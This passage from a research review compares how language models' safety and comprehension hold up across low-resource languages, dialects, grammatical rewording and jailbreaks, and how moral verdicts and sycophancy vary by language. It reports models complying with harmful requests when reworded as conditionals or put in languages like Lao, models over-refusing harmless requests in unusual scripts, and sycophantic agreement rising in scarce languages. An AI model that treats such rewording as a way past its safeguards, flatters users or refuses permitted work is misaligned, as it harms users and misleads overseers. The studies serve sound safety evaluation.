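For GPT-4.1, the languages rank in the same order on both measures, apart from a tie between Lao and Igbo. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the only reversal is a tiny one between English and Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4, the fourth commercial model, has a few small reversals. A single factor that lowers caution by more percentage points than understanding could therefore explain most of the results for these three models. Whatever the cause, it matters for safety that GPT-4.1 opened 88.5% of the harmful pages in Lao while understanding 94.3% of the requests.

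Gemini 2.5 Flash is an exception to the pattern. It understood 99.0% of requests in both Hindi and Lao, but left 60.1% of the pages unopened in Hindi and none in Lao. A loss of understanding can't explain this difference. Oddly, though, the model opened every page in exactly two languages. The researchers excluded requests that failed for technical reasons, which may have distorted the rate.

In the same comprehension test, models also labelled each request as harmful or safe, which shows whether recognition of harm weakens even when a model has understood the request. Among requests they understood, the small open models labelled 67.0% harmful in English and between 57.9% and 71.7% in the four low-resource languages. The mid-size models labelled 80.7% harmful in English and between 73.6% and 82.7% in the other languages.

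The small models' recognition of harm therefore changed far less than their understanding. However, the requests that a model understands in Igbo may be unusually plain, and their harm may be easier to spot.

A model can recognise harm well and still respond badly. In *AfriGuard*, a 9-billion-parameter version of AfriqueQwen classified requests in African languages as safe or unsafe with an F1 score of 90.6%, a measure that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. Its replies in those languages scored 55.1 for safety, compared with 77.4 in English. They also scored 46.3 for linguistic quality, so poor writing probably accounts for part of the gap.

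### Languages a model half knows

Models might become less safe while still understanding requests in languages they know moderately well, and lose both safety and understanding in languages they barely know. Some of the paired results fit this pattern when changes are measured in percentage points. In Lao, the commercial models' understanding fell by 5 points, while the share of harmful pages they left unopened fell by 37. In Igbo, the small open models understood 10.0% of requests and left 7.8% of harmful pages unopened.

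The results for the mid-size open models do not fit the hypothesis. These models understood 60.1% of the Igbo requests, so they are a reasonable example of knowing a language moderately well. Their understanding was 40 points lower than in English, but the share of pages they left unopened was only 8 points lower. The ratings in *AfriGuard* do not support the hypothesis either, because none of the ten models lost more points on safety than on linguistic quality.

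The data are too limited to settle the question. The mid-size group has only two models. The clearest support comes from one kind of test and depends on measuring the losses in percentage points.

The amount of text in a language is also a poor substitute for measuring how well a model knows it. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) classes Swahili, Bengali and Javanese as low-resource languages, but reports that harmful requests succeeded against Qwen3-8B 94.9% of the time in Swahili, 22.2% in Bengali and 19.7% in Javanese. The model may know Swahili just well enough to comply, or the scoring may count garbled Swahili as help. Comprehension scores for the same requests in each language would help distinguish these explanations.

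## Unusual wording in a familiar language

A request can also be hard to process in a language that a model knows well if it is in dialect, full of typing errors or phrased in a roundabout way. Large models can clearly read English, whereas it may be uncertain how well they understand a low-resource language. However, rewording a request may slightly change its meaning.

### Perplexity

Perplexity is a common measure of how unfamiliar a text is to a model. As a model processes a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the token that actually comes next was given probability *p*, its surprise is −ln(*p*), which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, the perplexity is about 6.3, which means that, on average, they were about as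 hard to predict as a choice between six equally likely tokens. A typing error that lowers the last probability to 0.001 raises the perplexity to about 17.

Perplexity and disfluency are different. Faint print makes reading feel harder but leaves perplexity unchanged, because the tokens are the same. A famous passage from the King James Bible may be hard for a modern reader and still have very low perplexity, because it appeared many times in the model's pretraining data. A phone number is easy to read but has high perplexity, because its digits are hard to predict.

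High perplexity doesn't necessarily mean a model will do worse, either. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy Claude models lost under 28 jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or formatting a request to get past a model's safeguards. The loss grew with the number of tokens a jailbreak added (rank correlation 0.69). After they controlled for length, perplexity had no detectable relation to the loss (0.13, *p* = .50), though with only 28 jailbreaks they could have missed a moderate one.

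### Mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *Jailbroken* that refusals can fail in unusual styles for the same reason as in low-resource languages: a model may have learned to understand a style in pretraining but never learned to refuse requests written in it. They called this mismatched generalisation and warned that it could get worse in larger models, which would understand more kinds of text while their safety training stayed just as narrow.

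If this explanation is right, models should refuse harmful requests less often when the wording is common in pretraining but rare in safety training, while still understanding the requests as well. They should not refuse harmless requests more often. Adding examples of refusals in that wording to safety training should also restore the refusals. The explanation would be doubtful if understanding fell as much as refusals, if the added examples made no difference, or if unusual wording generally made models refuse more.

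Perplexity is the wrong measure of unfamiliarity for this purpose. An ordinary question may be rare in safety training but still have low perplexity, because questions are common on the web.

### Commands, questions and conditionals

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test, reported in *Mood Matters*. They took 100 harmful requests phrased as commands and 100 harmless ones on related subjects, and had a model rewrite each in seven other grammatical forms, such as questions and conditional sentences. They tested 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and counted a harmful request as a failure if at least one of ten attempts produced a harmful reply. Conditionals had the highest failure rate for every model, 15 to 71 percentage points above the rate for commands. In three of the eight model families, the increase in failures was bigger for the larger model.

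The rise measured over ten attempts is larger than a user making one request would see. For Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model that Klerings and colleagues studied more closely, the rise was 60 points with ten attempts and 24 with one. With one attempt, the model refused 100% of harmful commands and 25% of harmless ones. It refused 76% of harmful conditionals and 8% of harmless ones.

Gemma refused both harmful and harmless requests less often, and the gap between the two rates shrank only from 75 to 68 points. The new wording seems mainly to have made the model more likely to answer any request, which fits mismatched generalisation. But refusals of harmful requests fell further on the logistic scale than refusals of harmless ones, so Gemma may also have become worse at telling them apart. In the low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues tested, by contrast, refusals of harmless requests rose.

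The researchers also trained a classifier on the models' activations for commands and found that it identified harmful commands about equally well in every form. They conclude that the models' recognition of harm stays intact. But the classifier was only about 70% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Classifying the commands by whether Gemma refused them was 87.5% accurate, so the classifier probably misses some of the information that refusals depend on.

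Their training experiment is more convincing. In the post-training data for three open model families, 59% to 87% of prompts, depending on the dataset, ended in a command rather than a question. Klerings and colleagues trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B from the same pretrained model, changing only the safety examples. The table shows how often each version gave at least one harmful reply in ten attempts.

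| Form of the harmful request | No safety examples | Safety examples as commands | Safety examples in mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |
| Nominalised (verbs turned into nouns) | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
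| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |

The model applied what it learned from commands to statements, but hardly at all to conditionals. Training on mixed examples fixed most of the problem, while accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed (63.7% against 62.9%). This is good evidence that gaps in the safety data cause many of these failures, but it doesn't show that the fix would extend to forms missing from the new mixture. The model also became less safe with plain commands, perhaps because it had seen fewer of them.

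The MMLU questions kept their usual wording, so the scores don't show how well the models understood conditional requests. Indirect wording can also reduce competence. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tested agents that search and handle email, and found that indirect wording lowered their performance in all six combinations of model and system, significantly in five. Only harmful replies counted as failures in the tests by Klerings and colleagues, so the models must have understood many of the requests. But without accuracy scores on questions in the same grammatical forms, we cannot tell whether safety fell further than competence.

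### Dialect and typing errors

Singlish is an English creole spoken in Singapore, with vocabulary and grammar from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) built prompts around posts from Singaporean forums, half of them toxic. Llama 3 8B refused 15.6% of the toxic prompts, while SEA-Lion, a version of it adapted for South-East Asian languages, refused 9.3%.

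After training on Singlish examples, the best version of SEA-Lion refused 99.6% of the toxic prompts and only 1.0% of the safe ones. Its scores on general benchmarks fell by about 3%. The share of toxic replies fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%, although the paper's abstract reports a 99% reduction in toxicity.

The repair is consistent with mismatched generalisation, but also with the model never having learned to refuse much in any variety of English. Lim and colleagues note that SEA-Lion had no explicit safety training, and they did not test the same prompts in standard English. The study therefore doesn't show that Singlish weakened refusals.

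Haq and Saldías (2026) did include standard English in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They asked two models to complete about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, with the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singlish. Other versions used standard English but began by stating the user's race or nationality. They report that dialect acts as a "jailbreak", reducing refusals to almost zero.

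That conclusion depends on comparing dialect with the stated identities. One model, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused. The other, Gemma-3-12B, asked for more information or otherwise evaded the task 95 times with plain standard English, slightly more often with African American English (116 times) and less often with Singlish (16 times). It did so 630 times when the user claimed to be a Black man. The study provides little evidence about whether dialect weakens safety, because the requests were not harmful and only 38 of the 1,743 non-compliant responses were outright refusals.

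Dialect could still interfere with safety training. Developers often decide which behaviour to reinforce by using a reward model, which scores candidate answers. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that some reward models reversed their preferences when researchers rewrote the text in African American Language, including when one answer was harmful. A model trained on such scores would learn less reliably when to refuse requests in that dialect.

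Most of the evidence on typing errors concerns competence. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) cites earlier work in which a few typing errors substantially reduced performance on reasoning tasks. Some refusal tests also include misspellings. *PsychoSafe* (2026) lists them among the variations in SORRY-Bench, along with slang, uncommon dialects and technical terms. To compare the effects on competence and refusal, researchers would have to put the same errors into harmful requests and questions with known answers.

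### Whether answers get worse when safeguards fail

Research on jailbreaks has come closer to such a comparison. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argued that many reported successes were hollow, because the model no longer refused but its reply was useless. For example, they tried to reproduce a result that Yong and colleagues had reported for GPT-4 in Scots Gaelic, and got mostly vacuous or incoherent replies. Their test, StrongREJECT, scores each reply to a harmful request as:

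score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal and a willing reply with no useful content both score 0. A willing reply rated 0.5 for specificity and 0.25 for how convincing it is scores 0.375.

This score combines willingness and ability, so Souly and colleagues ran two further experiments to measure ability alone. In the first, they applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests and gave them to a model without safety training. In the second, they applied the same jailbreaks to 171 MMLU questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in ordinary models also tended to lower the quality or accuracy of the answers.

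Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss using questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse harmless questions about maths or biology, then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / original accuracy

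The calculation leaves out refusals, so they don't count as lost ability. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems, but one jailbreak had a tax of about 91%, which left accuracy at around 8%. Other jailbreaks removed the refusals with almost no loss of accuracy. A jailbreak's success rate did not predict its tax, so safety and competence don't have to decline together.

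Nikolić and colleagues did not find that larger models lost less accuracy when jailbroken, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues did. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, compared with 7.7% for the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 when it reasoned at length. Most of their jailbreaks disguised the text, and stronger models are better at reading disguised text, which probably explains part of the disagreement. The loss was also larger on difficult science questions (21.8%) than on questions that mainly required recall (12.0%).

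These studies cannot show whether safety or understanding fails first when wording is unusual but isn't a jailbreak. People design jailbreaks to defeat refusals and keep the ones that work, so a large fall in safety is partly a result of selection. Even so, on three models protected by a separate filter, Zhu, Wang and colleagues found that the filter still blocked nearly every request under many of the jailbreaks, including some that greatly reduced accuracy.

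### Rewording that changes the request

If new wording makes a request less harmful, a model that refuses it less often is working as intended. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusals disappeared when researchers rewrote requests for usable material to ask for something inert.

The same confound can raise refusal rates. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) edited requests for help with misconduct and gave both versions to eight models. Turning a request to do something into a question about whether it was acceptable raised refusals from 52% to 88%. In the experiments by Klerings and colleagues, questions still sought the harmful content, and they lowered refusals. The models in the misconduct study recognised at least 94% of the edited requests as misconduct, but a question about whether faking data is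 acceptable could pass that check without asking for faked data.

Rewording a question can also remove information needed to answer it. To separate the effect of harmful words from that of strange ones, Nikolić and colleagues rewrote school maths problems to be about crimes, then rewrote those versions to be about unicorns and magic potions. Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1% of the original kind of problem but only 52.0% of the unicorn versions. The odd subject may have made the problems harder for the model, but two rounds of automatic rewriting may also have lost necessary details. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) similarly warns that heavy typing errors can make essential details unrecoverable.

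Researchers can reduce the problem by asking people who have not seen the original request what the reworded one is for. Scoring replies by the harmful help they contain also helps avoid counting an innocent answer as a failure.

### Refusing harmless requests

Models can also refuse harmless requests because of their phrasing. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to judge whether texts were offensive. Several older open models often refused when the prompt did not require an answer, and Llama 3 8B did so 54.6% of the time. The phrasing made little or no difference when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

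In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the nearest machine equivalent of a hard-to-read font. They gave four models 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on matching themes, first in ordinary text and then in unusual characters, with a note explaining the format. The models could read back 88% to 98% of the altered text.

| Model | Harmful refused, ordinary | Harmless refused, ordinary | Harmful refused, unusual | Harmless refused, unusual |
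|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones altogether when they were written in the unusual characters. Testing only harmful requests would miss this, because all four models look safe on those, and Mistral looks much safer than before. In two of the four models, the loss of this distinction came from the accompanying note rather than the characters, so difficulty reading the text was not the main cause in those two.

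This is the opposite of what mismatched generalisation predicts, but a second set of characters gave a different result. Tülu read these perfectly but refused only 44% of harmful requests and 6% of harmless ones, as the theory predicts. Mistral could not read them at all and refused everything.

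## Moral dilemmas put to models in several languages

Refusing to help a burglar is a different task from deciding whether to push a man off a bridge. A fair comparison with the trolley experiments requires asking models for moral judgments in languages they handle well and in languages they handle poorly.

If models showed the effect that Costa and colleagues reported in people, a model would accept pushing the man off the footbridge more often in a language it handles less well, but would give much the same answer to the switch dilemma and still answer factual questions about both stories correctly. Other causes would produce different patterns of answers.

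| Cause | Footbridge | Switch | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like effect | More utilitarian | Little change | Still correct |
| Guessing | Towards 50% | Towards 50% | More errors |
| Missing the push | More utilitarian | Little change | Errors about the push |
| Norms in that language's texts | Either direction | Either direction | Still correct |

The test also needs models with different strongest languages, such as English and Chinese, to separate the effect of using a foreign language from the effect of culture. Costa and colleagues separated the two by testing native speakers of English and Spanish. The stories should be new, since models have probably read many discussions of the original footbridge case. The closest existing studies each lack some part of this design.

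### Early tests

Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, asked whether models show a foreign-language effect. They gave GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B four dilemmas in English and six other languages. One was the Heinz dilemma, about whether a man should steal a drug, and the others set personal values against professional or community ones. The models could answer yes, no or "can't decide", and the researchers ran each of the six possible orders of these options five times.

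The order often changed the answer, especially outside English. Averaged over the three models and four dilemmas, a model gave its most common answer 93% of the time in English, 80% in Swahili and 79% in Hindi. A researcher who used only one order could easily have mistaken this instability for an effect of language.

Agarwal and colleagues then told the models to decide by a stated principle, such as putting loyalty before impartiality. Each principle also appeared in reverse, so a model that ignored the principles would be right about half the time. GPT-4 was right 93.3% of the time in English, 71.5% in Swahili and 62.7% in Hindi. Its lead over chance in Hindi was less than a third of its lead in English. The task tests competence as much as morality, and the scores show that GPT-4 was much less competent in Swahili and Hindi than in English. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the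 differences between languages reflect culture or just poor performance.

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models in 107 languages which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The groups differed in number, age, sex, fitness, social status or species. The test includes choices between more and fewer lives, which resemble the switch dilemma, but nothing like the footbridge dilemma.

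The researchers combined each model's six preferences into a single measure of how far they were from human answers to similar questions. For most models, this distance was not clearly related to how many people speak the language. This is only weak evidence that difficulty doesn't matter, because the number of speakers is a poor guide to how well a model knows a language. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers and Icelandic a few hundred thousand, yet there is much more Icelandic text online.

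Measuring a model's distance from human answers can also miss guessing. The models furthest from people tended to have extreme preferences, so guessing could bring their answers closer to the human average. Llama 3.1 70B always spared humans over pets in most languages, but did so less often in a group of languages that includes Georgian and Filipino. Jin and colleagues describe this as the model valuing animals more, but misreading some of the questions would produce the same result.

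In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave 12 scenarios, including both trolley cases, to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet. The scenarios came from earlier studies in which Persian–English bilinguals had answered in their first or second language. Both models gave utilitarian answers to some scenarios and deontological answers to others. But comparing a model with two groups of people doesn't show whether the model's answers change with the language.

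### Different judgments, similar reasoning

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They scored how well the models' judgments matched human ones on four sets of moral questions, with 1 meaning that every answer matched. Two sets were originally in English and one in Chinese, and the researchers translated these into the other languages. For the fourth, UniMoral, people had written and judged the scenarios separately in each language.

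The models did best in English on the two English sets, as expected, since English speakers supplied the answers. On the Chinese set they did best in Russian, but scored only 0.51. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 0.5 if the right answers were evenly split. Small differences between languages mean little when scores are that close to chance.

The contrast is clearest in UniMoral, where the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Farid and colleagues point out that neither translation nor the origin of the answers can explain these differences, because the scenarios and judgments were native to each language. But this means the scenarios differed between languages, and some sets may have been harder than others.

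The Hindi score is suspiciously low. If two answers are equally common, a model that always gives the same one scores about 0.33 on this measure. Many Hindi answers may therefore have been unusable or given without regard to the scenario, which was also a problem with the Tibetan ethics questions. Native speakers checked samples of the translated sets, but that shows only that people could understand the questions.

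The researchers took explanations from the best model, Qwen3.5-27B, and had another model score them for ten ethical theories. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common kind in five languages, but in Hindi the most common was reasoning about duty. If models became more utilitarian in languages they handle less well, Hindi should have shown the most utilitarian reasoning. The result is therefore evidence against a human-like effect, but it is only suggestive, because the explanations did not concern the footbridge dilemma and may not reflect what produced the answers. An expert who checked 20 explanations each in Hindi and English also disagreed with the automatic scores twice as much in Hindi (0.14 against 0.07).

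The contrast between varied judgments and similar reasoning is also weaker than it appears, because the judgments came from 13 models but the main analysis of reasoning used only the most accurate one. That model's judgments may have varied less than the others'.

The judgments did not clearly follow local culture either. UniMoral includes data on the moral values of the human judges in each language. Their concern about care and harm did not significantly predict the models' choices in any of the six languages, and their other values did so only occasionally.

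Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, reached a similar conclusion with survey questions. They asked GPT-4o-mini to rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable acts such as bribery, divorce and abortion are, and averaged ten answers per question in each language. The answers varied between languages but matched local opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

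Averaging ten answers removes much of the random variation but doesn't correct a consistent misreading. The model can't have been answering at random throughout, because random answers would have averaged 5.5, and its answers on tax cheating and bribery stayed near "never justifiable" for almost every country.

### The language of the question and the language of the reasoning

When a model receives a dilemma in Chinese, it usually reasons in Chinese too. If its verdict differs from the one it gives in English, the cause could be reading the dilemma in Chinese or reasoning about it in Chinese. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated the two by testing all four combinations of input and reasoning language in English and Chinese. They set the reasoning language by telling each model that it was a native speaker of that language and had to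 think only in it.

Nine models completed all four combinations. They judged 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 stories adapted from a Chinese collection. The researchers measured how much each change of language shifted the share of story authors a model judged to be in the wrong, ignoring direction. They also counted how many individual verdicts reversed, and the table shows the average of these counts over the nine models.

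| What changed language | Shift, Reddit stories | Shift, Chinese stories | Verdicts reversed, Reddit | Verdicts reversed, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The story | 3.5 points | 3.3 points | 18.3% | 16.1% |
| The reasoning | 7.2 points | 6.9 points | 17.8% | 13.1% |

Changing the reasoning language shifted the overall rate about twice as much as changing the story's language did, but it did not reverse more verdicts. The shift was larger because fewer of the reversals cancelled each other out. On the Reddit stories, about two thirds of the reversals caused by changing the reasoning language were from blaming the author to excusing them.

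Reasoning language had the larger effect in every version, including one in which the researchers retranslated the Reddit stories with Google Translate, but the factor of two is uncertain. The rates that Li and colleagues list for individual models give average shifts of about 11 and 7 points for the Reddit stories, and 6 and 2 for the Chinese ones, where the first figure in each pair is the effect of reasoning language. In the six models that nearly always reasoned in the language they were told to use, the shifts were 5.2 and 3.5 points.

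Reasoning in Chinese does not make an English story harder for the model to read, so reading difficulty cannot explain the larger shift. Reading difficulty could contribute to the reversals that follow a change in the story's language, since misreading would change verdicts in both directions, but ordinary instability would do the same. Li and colleagues ran each combination once, with randomness in word choice turned off, and did not measure how often a simple rewording reverses a verdict. Jin and colleagues measured this in two Llama models and found that two paraphrases of the same dilemma led to different answers about 19% of the time. That is as often as a change of language reversed verdicts, although the models and dilemmas were different.

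The direction of the shift is also evidence against the idea that models are more lenient in languages they know less well. Ernie, Qwen and DeepSeek come from Chinese companies and presumably know Chinese well. Yet Ernie blamed the author in 54.9% of the Reddit stories when everything was in English and in 30.9% when everything was in Chinese. Qwen and DeepSeek also blamed authors less often in Chinese, by 13 and 12 percentage points. If weaker language skills caused the leniency, these three models should have been the least likely to be more lenient in Chinese, although they may still be stronger in English.

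On the Chinese stories, Ernie never reasoned in English when told to, yet it blamed 43.6% of the authors under that instruction, compared with 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. The instruction may therefore have affected its verdicts without changing the language of its reasoning, perhaps by telling Ernie that it was a native English speaker.

Some explanations referred explicitly to culture. In one story, a woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with her, not to shower together. With everything in English, a model's verdict was that she was wrong to restrict guests under great stress. With everything in Chinese, the verdict was that she was not at fault, on the grounds that hosts may set rules and that shared bathing is awkward in Chinese families. The researchers chose such cases because the verdicts had reversed, so the cases illustrate a possible cause but don't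 show how common it is.

*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) provides further evidence against a general reading problem. It compared moral ratings in nine languages for stories that hinted at institutional circumstances, stated them outright or left them out. The ratings differed most between languages for stories that only hinted at the circumstances. For stories that stated them, the differences were about as small as for stories that left them out.

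If the models had struggled with the language in general, their ratings should have been more spread out in all three versions. They may instead have filled the gaps with assumptions from texts in each language. But hints may be especially easy to miss in a language the models handle less well, so comprehension could still play a part.

Difficulty could still have an effect in languages that models know badly. Models train on a huge amount of text in both Chinese and English, and Li and colleagues asked no factual questions about the stories. They compare their result with the human foreign-language effect, but excusing someone in a family quarrel is a different judgment from sacrificing one person to save five.

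### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong or propose something dangerous. Measuring it tests whether a model keeps to a judgment under slight social pressure, though it doesn't involve a moral dilemma. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, across 38 languages.

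The researchers paired each prompt with two fixed replies, one agreeing with the user and one disagreeing or refusing. They calculated the average log-probability per token that the model gave each reply, and counted the reply with the higher average as the model's preference. This avoided garbled replies because the models didn't have to write anything.

The table shows how often the models preferred to agree. The scarcest group contains five languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that are almost absent from post-training data. The last two columns show how much more often the models preferred to agree in this group than in high-resource languages.

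| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Scarcest | Rise, dangerous topics | Rise, neutral topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% | 12.5 points | 10.2 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% | 19.8 points | 18.2 points |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% | 14.2 points | 17.9 points |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% | 28.8 points | 29.0 points |
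| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% | 13.7 points | 12.7 points |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% | 40.9 points | 34.6 points |

Most of the rise could come from guessing, because a model with no preference would choose the agreeing reply half the time. Guessing can't explain why three models ended up 5 to 7 points above 50%, or why some passed 70% on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. But the agreeing replies may have been more probable as text, regardless of the user's opinion. Scoring the same two replies after an unrelated prompt would show whether that opinion made the difference.

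Shah and colleagues are alarmed that agreement rose about as much on dangerous topics, such as illegal activities, as on neutral ones, such as entertainment. This similarity suggests a general loss rather than a selective weakening. If safety training had failed while the model's other abilities remained intact, agreement should have risen mainly on the dangerous topics.

The results seem to depend on how well a model knows a language. Sarvam-M, built for Indian languages, showed no rise in the low-resource group, which includes many Indian languages, but a very large rise in the scarcest group. However, the researchers did not test comprehension. Two fluent speakers per language checked the translations, which rules out many bad prompts, but the models could still have misread the dilemmas.

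Shah and colleagues argue that when a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) breaks a language's words into many pieces, the model represents the meaning less well and its safety training fails to take effect. Their evidence is correlational, though they describe it as causal, and languages whose words are badly split also tend to have little training text. They also counted tokens per word by treating spaces as word boundaries. Khmer, Lao and Burmese do not normally put spaces between words, so this method makes their words look far more fragmented than they are.

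### Whether a model has a native language

The emotional explanation of the human effect depends on how people learn languages. Children learn their first language from people who comfort and scold them, whereas many people learn a foreign one years later in a classroom. A model learns all its languages mainly by predicting text, without childhood experiences that tie English words to fear or shame.

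Barabadi and colleagues suggest that models and people using a second language may both favour utilitarian answers because both are emotionally distant. On that view every language is foreign to a model, so its answers should be about as utilitarian in English as in Swahili, and emotional distance can't explain a difference between them. A weaker version of the idea could explain one. A model's English training text may link words for harm to condemnation more often than its Swahili text does, which would give the English words more influence on its answers. The studies described here did not measure this.

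Geipel and colleagues proposed that moral rules are harder to recall in a foreign language, and this explanation is easier to apply to models. Models learn prohibitions largely from English examples and may apply them less reliably in other languages. If so, deontological choices should become rarer in languages that models handle less well. The duty-based reasoning that Farid and colleagues found in Hindi does not fit this prediction.

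Peressotti and colleagues suggest that people associate a language with the settings where they use it. Something roughly similar also applies to models, since their training texts in each language come from different settings. Farid and colleagues searched the training data of one model, OLMo 2, for phrases from its answers. At least 85% of the matching web pages were in the language of the answer. But a search for identical phrases will mostly find pages in the same language, so this doesn't show that those pages shaped the judgments.

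Dias Costa argues that some moral reasons are hard to express in a language the speaker knows poorly. The same could be true of models that write out their reasoning. Li and colleagues' design could test this if it included a language the model writes badly and if researchers scored the model's reasons as well as its verdicts.

These studies give no evidence that models feel disfluency, but researchers can still measure whether a model reasons for longer when a text is hard. Misreading means the same thing in people and models, so researchers could test models for it with the kind of factual questions that Nadarevic and colleagues gave their participants.
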